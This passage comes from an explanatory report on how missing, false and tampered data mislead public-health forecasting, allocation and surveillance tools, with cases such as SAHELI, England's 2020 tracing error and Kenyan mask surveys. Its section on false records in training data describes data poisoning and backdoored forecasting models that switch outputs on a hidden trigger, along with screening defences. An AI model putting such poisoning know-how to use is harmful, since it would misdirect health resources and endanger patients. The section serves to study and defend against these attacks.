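Of the individual models and three ensembles, only the Hub's main ensemble beat dividing resources by population, with 16% less avoidable unmet need. Forecasters that did well or poorly on the weighted interval score (WIS) generally did the same on the allocation score, but the ensemble with the best WIS came only fourth on allocation.

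The difference was clearer in single weeks. For 3 January 2022, when 19,581 people entered hospital, CU-select had the best allocation score, 669. Its forecasts were generally too low, which gave it a mediocre WIS of 133, but they reflected the states' relative needs fairly well. JHUAPL-Bucky had a much better WIS of 102, but its allocation score was twice as bad, at 1,358. Allocating by its forecasts would have sent too much to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. An agency that chose JHUAPL-Bucky over CU-select that week because of its better WIS would have left almost 700 more people without a resource that had been sent to another state.

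The choice hardly mattered in the quiet weeks at the start and end of the wave. The average score across all models was below 100 for the first three Mondays in December and the last three in February. Scores were highest when national admissions were close to 15,000, once as admissions rose and again as they fell.

This experiment did not inject data faults. The forecasters used whatever hospitals had reported by each deadline, so the scores reflect ordinary gaps and delays. But nobody can tell from the scores how much of the unmet need came from bad data rather than bad modelling. It was also a somewhat unfair test of the models, because the teams had not built their forecasts for this purpose. They submitted 23 points on each probability distribution, and Gerding and colleagues had to fill in the rest.

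Allocating by population share is a safe alternative when hospital data are faulty, because census figures don't depend on hospital reports and missing or late reports can't distort them. It also costs almost nothing, so a forecast has to beat it to be worth using for this decision. The main ensemble's lead over population shares was small enough that a 19% rise in its allocation score would have erased it. Whether losing a fifth of hospital reports would cause such a rise probably depends on which hospitals stopped reporting. A loss spread evenly over the country might hardly change how the ensemble divides resources, while the same loss concentrated in Florida and California could make the allocation much worse.

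Population shares may also have done unusually well because Omicron reached the whole country within weeks. They would be a poor guide to an outbreak confined to a few states.

### SAHELI: choosing which mothers to call

Real allocation tools often ration staff time rather than equipment. One of the best-studied is SAHELI, which the Indian non-profit ARMMAN used from April 2022 to decide which women should get a phone call from a health worker. ARMMAN sends automated health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the international poverty line. Around 22% drop out within three months. A personal call can bring a woman back, but there are far too few workers to call everyone.

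The work began with *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Nishtala, Madaan and colleagues, 2021), which analysed the past call records of more than 300,000 women to find out who was likely to stop listening. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reviews the five-year project that followed, which reached more than 350,000 mothers.

SAHELI works in four steps:

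1. It classes each woman as "engaging" if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds that week, and as "not engaging" otherwise.
2. A neural network uses details from her registration, such as age, education, income and number of children, to predict how likely she is to move between the two states, with and without a call.
3. The program turns these probabilities into a priority score, the *Whittle index*. This is the reward the program would need for leaving her alone before that became as good as calling her. A woman who would benefit a lot from a call has a high index.
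4. Each week, the women with the highest scores go on the call list, up to the number of calls that staff can make.

Researchers call this kind of problem a *restless multi-armed bandit*, after slot machines. It is "restless" because the women's behaviour keeps changing whether or not anyone calls them.

In a first trial with 23,003 women, SAHELI reduced the fall in engagement over seven weeks by 32% compared with making no calls. Calling women in rotation reduced it by only 5%, which could easily have been chance. A second trial divided 9,000 women into three equal groups and compared two ways of training the neural network. The version trained to predict the women's behaviour as accurately as possible reduced the fall in engagement by 10%. The version trained to make choices that led to more listening, even if its predictions were less accurate, reduced it by 31%. As with the Omicron forecasts,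 more accurate predictions did not necessarily lead to better allocation.

There is also some evidence of a benefit to health. In a later randomised study, mothers who had received SAHELI's calls scored 0.31 on a question about whether they were still taking calcium pills after giving birth, compared with 0.24 for comparable mothers without calls. The mothers who received calls were also more likely to know their baby's birth weight. Verma and colleagues count a similar gain for iron pills as significant too, but its p-value of 0.098 is above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

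Two kinds of bad data could misdirect the calls, and the first is a wrong engagement record. Some women have unreliable access to a phone or a network, and a woman whose phone was off all week looks the same in the data as one who lost interest. Suppose that, among women with the same registration details, a call raises the chance of listening next week from 20% to 50% for those who have stopped listening, but only from 85% to 90% for those who haven't. If a network fault makes an active listener look inactive, the program will overestimate the benefit of calling her, at 30 percentage points instead of 5.

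Even a low rate of such errors could fill much of the list. In the second trial, each group that received calls had 3,000 women and 300 calls a week. If connection failures made 5% of the women in a group look inactive, and all 150 ranked near the top, they would take half the calls. Those calls would not all be wasted, since health workers also help with practical problems such as phone access. ARMMAN's database stores the reason when an automated call fails, which could in principle be used to distinguish connection failures from real inactivity. Verma and colleagues' definition of engagement makes no exception for failed calls.

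The second kind of error is a wrong registration detail, which would give a woman somebody else's probabilities. Before the health survey, the team had to remove invalid phone numbers and duplicates from its list. It then called 3,024 women and completed 1,554 interviews. Invalid registration details were one reason the other interviews weren't completed, but the review gives no figure for how common they were.

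Both trials used the programme's real records, so SAHELI's measured benefits already reflect any errors in those records. This is good evidence that the tool can work with imperfect data. But Verma and colleagues report no test in which they deliberately removed or altered records, so it is unknown how quickly the benefit would shrink if the data got worse. Training the network to make better choices does not protect against faulty data, because the network learns from recorded listening and would repeat any bias in the records.

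The randomised rollout of the medicine tool in Sierra Leone has the same limit, because it measured the benefit only with the data that clinics actually sent. It is hard to find published experiments that deliberately introduce errors into the data of an allocation tool in real use and then measure the harm to the people it serves. Most of the evidence that bad data misdirect resources therefore comes from arithmetic, like the two-place example, and from accidents.

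### The spreadsheet error that delayed contact tracing in England

The best-documented accident happened in England in autumn 2020, when a large part of an agency's input data disappeared for about a week. No AI was involved, but the case is useful because researchers could follow what happened next.

Laboratories sent positive COVID-19 tests to Public Health England, which passed them to a national contact-tracing service. Tracers phoned or messaged each infected person, asked for recent close contacts and told those contacts to stay at home. Between 25 September and 2 October, 15,841 cases did not get through. BBC News' *Excel* (2020) attributed this to an old spreadsheet format that could hold only about 65,000 rows. Each test result took up several rows, so a file could hold about 1,400 cases, and the transfer dropped the rest.

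According to The Independent, the health secretary told Parliament that officials had recognised the weakness in the summer and ordered an upgrade in August. By the time he spoke, tracers had contacted 51% of the missing cases.

The infected people received their results as usual and knew to isolate, but tracers did not reach their contacts in time. The error also distorted the published figures. Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, show that reported cases averaged 4,853 a day in the week before the discovery, then jumped to 10,436 on 3 October and 21,140 the next day as the backlog was added. Anyone forecasting from those totals would have seen a plateau followed by a sharp rise.

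### Did the error cost lives?

Fetzer and Graeber treated the accident as a *natural experiment*, an event that exposes some people or places to a change more or less by chance. Some districts had many more missing cases than others. If the districts were otherwise alike, any later difference between them should be due to the late tracing.

The government had not published the number of delayed cases in each district, so the researchers estimated it from old versions of the official data. For tests taken between 20 and 27 September, they subtracted the count as it stood on 2 October from the count in mid-November. This gave them 7,242 late cases in 315 districts, less than half the official total.

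They then used a method called *difference-in-differences*:

**estimated effect = later change in harder-hit districts − later change in less-affected districts**

For example, the districts of Adur and Watford had similar epidemics before the error, but Adur had 6.3 late cases per 100,000 people and Watford had 3.4. If infections then rose faster in Adur, the researchers would attribute the difference to the late cases. They formed 157 such pairs and also compared all the districts at once.

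In Fetzer and Graeber's main analysis, each case traced late was associated with 25 additional infections over the next six weeks. More cautious versions of the analysis gave a total of about 127,000 additional infections and 1,500 deaths. The published version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2021), instead reported that timely tracing was associated with 63% fewer later infections and 66% fewer deaths than tracing that started late.

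The loss of data also seems to have disrupted the tracing service after the error was fixed. Before the error, tracers reached over 80% of identified contacts within 24 hours. The share fell to just over 60% as the backlog arrived, and took about a month to recover. Tracers had to work through thousands of old cases as well as new ones, so people whose records had arrived on time may also have waited longer. Rising infections would also have added to the workload, though, and the national figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

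### Why the estimate may be too high

Late cases were not spread entirely at random. Fetzer and Graeber measured them per head, so a district with twice as many infections would have had about twice as many late cases even if the error had dropped the same share everywhere. Infections were rising across the country at the time, faster in some regions than in others. A district where infections were about to rise sharply for another reason, such as students returning to university, could therefore look as though the error had made its epidemic worse.

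The researchers did a lot to reduce this risk. They compared districts with similar case counts, testing and positivity in the preceding weeks, and controlled for 55 other characteristics, including the numbers of students and commuters. The results barely changed. They also calculated late cases the same way for dates the error had not affected, and those cases did not predict a later rise in infections. Still, no set of controls can rule out that infections began to accelerate locally in the same week as the error.

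Public behaviour is another possible confounder. Where the error made local figures look low, people may have taken fewer precautions, and the resulting infections would be due to the missing data but not to late tracing. Adjusting for Google's data on people's movements made no difference to the estimate, but those data don't fully rule out this explanation because they can't show whether people wore masks or kept their distance. Fetzer and Graeber advised against taking the size of their estimates at face value, since infections spread between districts and grow non-linearly.

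In *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023) followed individual records and found a much smaller effect. They compared 15,285 infected people whose cases went missing with 43,742 whose cases were reported normally at about the same time, and traced two further rounds of contacts.

| Outcome | Delayed cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from test to completed tracing of the case | 6 days | 3 days |
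| Contacts whom tracers successfully traced | 51% | 58% |
| Infection among contacts outside the household | 6.3% | 5.7% |
| Infection among *their* contacts outside the household | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Infection among all contacts in the second round | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| Hospital admission among contacts in the second round | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The delay caused tracers to miss about 2,400 of the 37,373 contacts in the delayed group. Infection also rose among contacts outside the household, who were the least likely to know they had been exposed. But most contacts lived with the infected person, and infection rates among them were no higher. Findlater and colleagues found no clear difference in hospital admissions or deaths, although deaths were too rare for the study to detect a small effect.

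The two studies' results differ widely. As a rough calculation, applying the higher infection rates to the number of contacts outside the household gives about 90 extra infections. Each would have had to lead to roughly 1,400 more within six weeks to produce Fetzer and Graeber's total of more than 125,000.

The record-based study probably misses some of the harm, however. It includes only contacts whom infected people reported, which leaves out strangers on a bus and anyone they preferred not to name. The error may also have harmed the comparison group. If the backlog slowed tracing for everyone, or if extra infections spread through a whole town, both groups would have done worse and the difference between them would have stayed small. Several members of the team worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which took over from the agency that had made the error, so they had some stake in the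 findings.

Reviewers have not resolved the disagreement. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing to Reduce Transmission of Infectious Diseases* reports both the higher mortality found in one study and the lack of effect on deaths found in the other. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* included one natural experiment on the failure of the tracing system. It rated this study as high quality but "not suggestive" of a benefit from tracing. The 12 modelling studies in the same review all reported a modest benefit, and the reviewers called the overall evidence inconclusive.

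The three-day delay and the missed contacts are well established, but a toll of 1,500 deaths looks doubtful. The harm is so uncertain partly because tracing was already slow. Even in the group without the error, tracing a case took a median of three days from the test to completion, by which time many contacts may already have passed on the virus. Losing input data could do more harm when a tracing service works quickly and reaches most contacts than when it has little effect.

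## What happens when people misreport or tamper with the data?

Strategic misreporting is done by people who gain from it, such as a clinic that exaggerates its cases to get more medicine. The spreadsheet error in England, by contrast, was an accident that benefited nobody. Tampering means altering data without authority, and it can affect both the live data and the past records a tool learns from.

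### Why lies don't average out

Suppose 100 clinics each treat 100 cases a week and make random counting errors, typically of about 20 cases in either direction. The errors mostly cancel, so the average of the 100 counts will usually fall between 96 and 104. If every clinic instead hides 20 cases, the average is 80, and adding 1,000 more clinics that do the same won't change it.

People also have the most reason to lie when a decision depends on their answer. The outbreak detector in the earlier worked example raised a warning when a district reported more than 130 cases. If the true count is 140, random errors could raise or lower the reported count, but an official who fears losing tourists would only lower it, and leaving out 10 cases would prevent the warning.

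When supplies are allocated according to reported need, people have a reason to exaggerate instead. In the earlier example, two districts with 1,000 cases each share 100 courses of a drug in proportion to reported cases. If one reports 1,500, it gets 60 courses instead of 50, which gives the other a reason to exaggerate too. If both report 1,500, each gets 50 again, but the agency now overestimates need by 50%.

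A model can learn to adjust for a consistent error in its data. But once an agency starts sending supplies where the model predicts need, the people who report the data have a new reason to exaggerate. The model was trained on data from before they had this reason, so it has not learned to adjust for the exaggeration.

Governments may misreport data too. King's College London's *Data manipulation concealed true human cost of pandemic, study finds* describes research suggesting that more than half of the world's governments may have manipulated official COVID-19 data. In the United States, Faust (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that CDC's internal measles dashboard still included two deaths in Pennsylvania after the agency's director had told staff to leave them out of the public total. Faust cited a Reuters report that the health secretary had asked for them to be excluded. Two deaths would hardly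 affect a forecast of measles cases, but a tool using the public figures would now have different data from one using the internal figures.

### What people said about masks and what observers saw

Kenya made masks compulsory in April 2020 and enforced the rule with harsh fines, so people had good reason to say they complied. In *Self-reported vs Directly Observed Face Mask Use in Kenya*, Jakubowski, Egger and colleagues (2021) compared reported and observed mask use in Ugunja, a subcounty near the Ugandan border. The team interviewed 1,960 people by phone about their outings to public places, and observers watched 9,533 people in 71 villages and 10 weekly markets.

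| Phone survey | Share | Observation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wears a mask | 76% | Mask over mouth and nose | 5% |
| Sometimes wears one | 12% | Mask visible but not worn correctly | 6% |
| Never wears one | 12% | No mask visible | 90% |

In the survey, 12% of respondents admitted that they went without a mask, but observers saw no mask on 90% of the people they watched. A model that used the survey answers would overestimate the number of mask wearers by a factor of more than eight.

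The gap is only a rough measure of lying, because the people interviewed and the people observed were separate samples. Someone who honestly answers "sometimes" could also walk past an observer without a mask. About 70% of the phone respondents were women, compared with 40% of the people observed, and the interviews began ten weeks before the observations. But these differences are too small to explain the result. The gap was 76 percentage points among women alone, and three-quarters of the answers were "always".

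In eastern Uganda, *Evaluation of a national program to distribute free face masks in Uganda* found a similar gap between reported and observed mask use. Correct use rose from 0.5% to only 1.1% of the people observed, although most survey respondents said they always or sometimes wore masks. An official relying on the survey would have had little idea how badly the programme had worked.

*Unmasking the truth* (Grépin, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) measured the same bias with a *list experiment*, which lets people admit to something without saying so directly. Half the respondents heard a list of four harmless activities, such as listening to the radio, and said only how many they had done in the past week. The other half heard the same list plus "didn't wear a mask when in public". If the first group averages 2.0 and the second averages 2.5, about half went without a mask.

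By this measure, answers to direct questions overstated mask-wearing by almost 40 percentage points in Kenya, 30 in Nigeria and 20 in Bangladesh. The bias also distorted comparisons between countries. When asked directly, almost 90% of Kenyans said they wore a mask all or most of the time, compared with 66% of Bangladeshis. Subtracting the estimated bias leaves roughly 50% and 46%, so most of Kenya's apparent lead disappears.

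Definitions also explain part of this gap. A person who wore a mask on most outings but forgot it once could truthfully give both answers. When Grépin and colleagues counted only people who said they wore a mask "all of the time", the gaps shrank considerably.

### A game between the public and a health authority

*Adversarial Data Modeling in Epidemiology* (Su, Das and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of lying as a *signalling game*, in which one side knows something and sends a message about it, and the other side decides how much to believe the message. In the paper's model, a health authority asks people every week whether they are vaccinated and whether they wear masks, then uses the answers to decide how strongly to recommend each measure.

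People who comply have no reason to lie. For the others, a false claim might protect a job or avoid a penalty. The researchers set the gain from lying about vaccination at 1 and the gain from lying about masks at 0.5, in arbitrary units. Both shrink as the epidemic gets worse, because closed businesses and new restrictions hurt liars too:

**gain from lying = (vaccination gain + mask gain) × e^(−0.5 × *R*)**

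*R* is the average number of people each infected person infects under current protection. The epidemic shrinks when *R* is below 1. Someone who lies about both measures gains 0.91 (1.5 × 0.61) when *R* is 1, but only 0.55 when *R* is 2.

In the model, people also place some value on the authority understanding their behaviour correctly, and they weigh this against what they gain from lying. This part is less convincing, because one person's answer barely affects an epidemic and a selfish person would still lie. Su and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the population as a single decision-maker that bears the consequences of its own lies, which probably makes honesty look easier to achieve than it is.

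The authority starts with an estimate of how many people comply and updates it with Bayes' theorem:

**belief that a person behaves in a certain way, given their report ∝ chance that such people send that report × their share of the population × fit with hospital admissions**

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". To see how the first two terms work, suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 wear masks and everyone answers the survey. The table shows how much a claim to wear a mask is worth in each of the game's three possible outcomes.

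| Outcome | Who lies | People who claim to wear a mask | Share of claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating | Nobody | 100 | 100% |
| Partial pooling | Half of the 900 non-wearers | 550 | 18% |
| Pooling | All 900 non-wearers | 1,000 | 10% |

In the separating outcome, different people send different messages, and the authority can believe them. In the pooling outcome, everyone sends the same message, so the authority learns nothing from the survey and keeps its earlier estimate that 10% of people wear masks. In partial pooling, which lies between the two, a claim still carries some information.

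The calculation requires the authority to know how often people lie. In the pooling outcome, where everyone says they wear a mask, an authority that took the answers at face value would conclude that the whole town wore masks.

Game theorists call an outcome an *equilibrium* if nobody would gain by changing only their own behaviour. Complete honesty is not an equilibrium in this model, because Su and colleagues' derivation shows that some people will start lying about masks if they gain anything at all by it. The separating outcome is therefore best treated as a benchmark that an authority could reach only by removing the rewards for lying.

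### How hospital admissions expose false reports

Hospital admissions are harder to misreport than mask-wearing, so the authority in the model uses them to check people's survey answers. It assumes that admissions equal 5% of current symptomatic infections. Suppose the survey answers imply that 400 people have symptoms, so the authority expects 20 admissions. If there are 50 instead, it infers that about 1,000 people have symptoms and concludes that protection is weaker than people claim. It then lowers its estimates of vaccination and mask-wearing and strengthens its recommendations until its predictions match the admissions.

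This check can show that something is wrong without showing what. The extra 30 admissions could mean that people lied about masks, that they lied about vaccination or that the disease had become more severe. Su and colleagues rule out the last possibility by keeping the 5% fixed.

They also assume that hospital admissions are reported completely and without delay, which often isn't the case. If a fifth of hospitals fail to report, the authority sees 40 admissions instead of 50, and the gap that should have exposed the false survey answers shrinks from 30 to 20. Missing hospital data and false survey answers could therefore make each other harder to detect, since both make the epidemic look smaller.

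### Does control survive widespread lying?

Su and colleagues simulated epidemics among 10,000 people for 26 weeks, running each scenario 100 times. They set the pattern of lying in each scenario instead of letting it develop. In every scenario, 30% of people didn't answer the survey. The simulations started with either a 5% vaccination rate and a 10% masking rate, or 15% for both. The table shows when *R* first fell below 1.

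| Reporting | Little initial protection | More initial protection |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who answers is honest | Week 17 | Week 5 |
| Some non-compliers lie | Week 24 | Week 9 |
| All non-compliers lie | Not within 26 weeks | Week 18 |
| No survey and no recommendations | Not within 26 weeks | Not within 26 weeks |

According to the paper's abstract, well-designed strategies can still control an epidemic when dishonesty is pervasive. In these simulations, that was true only with more initial protection, and even then control took 13 weeks longer than with honest answers. If each infected person infects 1.2 others and each round of infection takes two weeks, new infections more than triple in that time. With little initial protection, *R* stayed above 1 for the whole half-year when everyone lied.

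Su and colleagues calculated how much lying an authority could tolerate and still control the epidemic. The limit was lowest early in an outbreak, when few people were vaccinated or wearing masks. At that stage, an authority also knows least about the disease and is most likely to ask people what they are doing.

With little initial protection and some lying, an authority that adjusted its advice to survey reports and hospital admissions kept peak hospitalisation 36% lower than one whose advice varied at random. Vaccination coverage reached about 60% by week 10, compared with less than 20% under random advice. But this test can't separate the benefit of the survey from that of the hospital data. The same scenario reached control at week 22 in this test and week 24 in the main one, so differences of a week or two probably mean little.

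Control came later when the researchers increased the share of people who didn't answer than when they increased the rewards for lying. The first change delayed control by about seven weeks with honest reporting and five weeks with some lying. The second delayed it by only about two weeks. The two increases aren't on a common scale, but the result suggests that an authority should worry about people who don't answer as well as people who lie.

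The exact weeks depend heavily on the model's settings, some of which are puzzling. The listed values imply that each infected person would infect about 2.9 others if nobody were protected. The vaccine in the model prevents 45% of infections, so even if everyone were vaccinated, *R* would still be 2.9 × 0.55, or about 1.6. Control in the simulations must therefore depend partly on something else, perhaps immunity after infection. The ranking of the three kinds of reporting is more believable than the exact weeks. Memon and colleagues show the same ranking, but this is not independent confirmation because four researchers, including Su, worked on both papers.

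### When correcting for lies makes the estimate worse

The team also tested its method on *semi-synthetic* data. They took real vaccination and hospital records from 52 US jurisdictions over 27 weeks, added several kinds of simulated false reporting, and tried to recover the true vaccination level.

| Kind of false reporting added | Error in estimated vaccination |
|---|---|
| Depends on people's risk | About 72% lower than the best alternative |
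| Persists over time | About 34% lower |
| Coordinated among people | About 21% lower |
| Random, with an average of zero | About the same as simpler methods |
| A bias that drifts over time | Higher than methods that use the raw reports |

If the best alternative missed the true vaccination level by 10 percentage points, the new method would miss by about 3 points in the first case and 8 in the third. It had no clear advantage when the errors were random, which simpler methods can average out.

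The last row matters most for real use. A correction learned from how people lied last month will subtract the wrong amount if they lie differently this month, which adds a new error. This probably explains the poor result, although Su and colleagues didn't test it. In practice, the way people lie could easily change, since their reasons to lie change whenever a rule or penalty does. An authority would need an independent check, like the observers in Kenya, to know whether its correction was still helping.

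The researchers also designed the lies, and the three kinds that favoured their method match its assumptions. As evidence that real distortion has a structure, they point out that a small share of false COVID-19 posts attracted most of the attention on social media. But sharing a false story is different from lying to a health department, so this is weak evidence of how people answer surveys.

### False records in training data

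*Data poisoning* means planting false records in a model's training data so that it learns something wrong. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, tested its effect on seven methods for predicting numbers, using 26 datasets. When 2% of the records were false, the mean squared error rose by 50%. At 4%, it doubled for most methods. Because this measure squares each error, the typical error grew by less, roughly 22% and 41%.

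One of the datasets concerned warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause bleeding if the dose is too high and clots if it is too low. With 2% false records, the typical method's average dose error rose by 29%, and the number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose fell by 21%. The records came from 59 contributors, so 2% is about what one of them would normally supply. A method designed to resist outliers had only 1% more error, and removing suspicious records before training undid nearly all the damage to the other methods.

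A model trained on tampered data can still appear accurate. In *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied forecasting models that predict accurately on ordinary data but switch to a forecast of the attacker's choice when a certain pattern appears in the input. An agency that checked such a model only against past outcomes would probably approve it. On a scale from 0 (the hidden pattern has no effect) to 1 (it works completely), one attack averaged 0.644. Screening the data before training reduced this to 0.013.

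Those tests used traffic, weather and electricity data. The screening method looks for repetition beyond the normal daily cycle and compares many related series, most of which must be clean. Disease counts are often weekly and form much shorter series, so the method might not work as well on them.

Health researchers have mostly studied poisoning in other kinds of AI. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues reviewed 41 studies, mainly of language models and programs that read medical images, in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026). They conclude that 100 to 500 false examples can be enough to plant a hidden fault, regardless of the dataset's size. But in Müller and colleagues' tests, the damage grew with the share of false records. The results probably differ because the attacks had different aims. To make a model worse at everything, the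 false records have to outweigh the good data, while a hidden fault only requires enough examples of the rare pattern that triggers it.

The review's numbers are hard to apply to disease forecasting. A weekly national flu series has only 52 values a year, so 100 false ones would fill almost two years, and someone would probably notice. They would be far easier to hide in the training data of a model that uses daily reports from thousands of clinics.

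### Has anyone poisoned a public health tool?

No one seems to have documented a case of poisoned training data in a forecasting, outbreak detection or allocation tool that a health agency uses. Abtahi and colleagues describe attacks on systems that allocate donor organs and ventilators, but they label these as projections and "not documented incidents". Based on expert judgement rather than measurement, they estimate that poisoning of health AI would commonly go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months, and for more than a year in organ and ventilator allocation.

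Other warnings are similarly hypothetical. A Belfer Center paper considers how a hostile state might falsify the number or location of cases during an outbreak, but it calls this scenario speculative. The Israeli research institute INSS lists public health surveillance among the systems that data poisoning could affect. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) records an actual incident, but it concerns language models and other generative AI and names no public health tool.

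The lack of known poisoning cases is only weak evidence that none have happened, since a skilfully poisoned model passes ordinary tests and an agency might not publicise an attack. The attacks that health organisations do report are of a different kind. Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, analysed the methods of 44 hacking groups, malicious programs and campaigns that had targeted healthcare. They note that earlier threat models for clinical AI were based mainly on laboratory demonstrations, not on the record of real attacks. Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, has been the leading cause of breaches in that record since 2020. US authorities counted 1,710 security incidents in healthcare in the year to October 2024, 24% more than the year before.

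Ransomware can harm a public health tool even if the attackers don't know the tool exists. A hospital that loses its computers may stop sending reports, leaving the tool with missing data, as a government shutdown or a laboratory fault would.

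## How do tools that read news, posts and searches cope with false signals?

When hospitals stop sending reports, local news and social media may still mention an outbreak. *Event-based surveillance* looks for signs of disease in these sources instead of counting cases from clinics and laboratories. One such system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), scans news, social media and, in some countries, local radio. According to ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), 44 of the 47 countries in the World Health Organization's (WHO) African region use it.

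The main attraction of these tools is speed. Paudyal, Deschinkel and colleagues, who used a language model to sort 85,000 European news articles about animal disease, note that official tracking systems typically run about two weeks behind the start of an outbreak. Etien Luc Koua of WHO's African office told ICT&health that epidemic intelligence had cut detection time from seven days to two. The region also uses a phone-based alert system and shares laboratory results the same day, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reading the news. In Europe, ECDC's *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026) describes a multilingual tool called Epi+, which nine pilot countries will start using in 2027.

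### From a news story to an event on a list

These tools differ in detail, but most of them work in four steps:

1. The program collects articles and posts, often in many languages. EPIWATCH, an Australian system, gathers media reports, press releases, government reports and social media posts, according to *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced public health surveillance*.
2. It removes duplicates, so that an analyst does not read the same story twice.
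3. It extracts the disease, place, date and number of cases from each remaining text. Older programs look for keywords, and newer ones use a language model.
4. It ranks or filters the results and passes them to an analyst, who decides which events to verify.

Filtering can save a lot of reading. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* describes a two-week test of EIOS at Germany's Robert Koch Institute in 2023. An evaluator screened 35,546 articles from a broad feed, while a duty officer screened 1,138 from a narrow one. The institute's daily reports for those weeks included 20 signals, meaning events that staff thought worth passing on. On the day of screening, the broad feed contained 16 of them and the narrow feed 15. The narrow feed had 97% fewer articles and contained one fewer signal, although 20 signals are too few for a precise comparison.

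Even in the narrow feed, about one article in 76 contained a signal. The four signals missing from the broad feed came from restricted official sources, such as the European Union's warning system, so news monitoring could not have replaced official reports.

### Where errors enter

| Error | Example | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour | A post blames cholera for an outbreak of food poisoning | An outbreak that isn't happening |
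| Repetition | Ten websites rewrite one story | Ten events instead of one |
| Wrong date | An article looks back at last year's epidemic | An old outbreak that appears new |
| Translation error | "Suspected" becomes "confirmed" | A claim that seems better supported than it is |
| Invented detail | A language model supplies a case count that the article doesn't give | A precise but baseless number |

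A date can be wrong even when the source is reliable. *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (Consoli, Coletti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a WHO report on Nipah virus in the Indian state of Kerala. WHO published it on 31 May 2018, but the text dates the outbreak to 19 May. A program that used the publication date would place the outbreak 12 days late.

### One false report and five outlets

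Suppose a false post claims that 40 people in a town have cholera, and five news sites repeat it. Each site changes the headline and some of the wording, so a program that deletes only identical articles keeps all five. If the program treats each article as a report of a separate outbreak and adds up the cases, it records 200.

The copies also make the claim look much more likely to be true. Suppose one in ten such claims is true, which gives odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a source that investigates for itself is four times as likely to report an outbreak when there is one as when there isn't. By Bayes' theorem, each independent report multiplies the odds by four:

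**odds after *n* independent reports = odds before × 4ⁿ**

| How the program treats the five articles | Odds that the outbreak is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| As copies of one report | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| As five independent reports | 1,024 to 9 | 99% |

A probability of 31% might justify a phone call to the local health office, while 99% could look like grounds for a public warning.

Removing duplicate stories too aggressively can make a program miss real outbreaks. If two neighbouring towns have cholera outbreaks in the same week, their news stories will look alike, and a program that merges them may hide the second outbreak. Tracing each article back to its original source would help programs avoid both this mistake and counting one outbreak more than once, but news sites don't always name the source.

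### Google Flu Trends

Search data can mislead in a similar way, because people look up flu symptoms both when they are ill and when flu is in the news. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used Google searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Its estimates came out a week or two before the CDC's figures.

The tool later underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and at the peak of the 2012–13 season its estimate was about twice CDC's figure. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

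*AI-driven epidemic intelligence* attributes the overestimates to overfitting and to a failure to allow for searches prompted by media coverage. Overfitting means learning accidental patterns in past data that don't continue. Google's developers had compared about 50 million search terms with only a few years of weekly flu data. With so many terms, some will match the flu data by chance, or because people search for them in winter for other reasons.

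The underestimate in 2009 supports the overfitting explanation. That pandemic began in spring, when a model that had partly learned to detect winter would estimate too little flu, whereas heavy news coverage should have raised the estimate. Overfitting or news coverage could explain the overestimate in 2012–13, and so could Google's changes to its search suggestions, which affect what people type. Outsiders could not fully separate these causes because Google never published its list of search terms.

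### The Joint Research Centre's language models

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has been testing language models for outbreak monitoring since early 2024. *The Digital Health Perspectives* (2026), published by the centre, describes prototypes that extract outbreak details from EIOS material and write "storylines" based on WHO reports. The centre's August announcement, *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026), reported exploratory research showing that AI could help combine scattered outbreak information faster than manual review, but called human oversight essential before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance.

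Consoli and colleagues, most of whom also worked on *The Digital Health Perspectives*, measured error rates for an earlier version of the approach. Three open language models separately extract the disease, country, date, cases and deaths from each WHO outbreak report. If a report is longer than about 6,000 words, the models first summarise it in pieces, which creates another chance to lose a detail. The program then takes a majority vote, so if the models extract 15, 17 and 15 cases, it records 15.

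The researchers tested this on 171 outbreak reports that experts had labelled. In the table, *precision* is the share of extracted details that were correct, and *recall* is the share of the experts' details that the program found.

| Detail | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 99% | 93% |
| Date | 93% | 81% |
| Disease | 79% | 99% |
| Number of confirmed cases | 79% | 59% |

The program did worst on case counts, which an agency would rely on if it ranked events by size. About a fifth of the counts it extracted were wrong, and it missed about two-fifths of those the experts had recorded.

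Some of the errors in disease names may come from differences in labelling rather than misreading. All ten individual models in the comparison, including GPT-4, had a precision between 71% and 77% on this task. Such similar scores would be surprising if each model were making its own mistakes. The finished database lists 570 events under "avian influenza" and another 51 under "H5N1", which is a type of avian influenza. An analyst who searched for only one of these names would miss events, and a program could count one outbreak twice.

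Repetition may also have inflated the case counts. Consoli and colleagues compared their yearly totals for Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) in Saudi Arabia with official figures. The two were clearly related, but the researchers suspect their program overcounted in 2013 because early WHO reports included possible cases along with confirmed ones. WHO updates also often repeat running totals, which may have added to the overcount, and the database has 201 separate events for MERS in Saudi Arabia.

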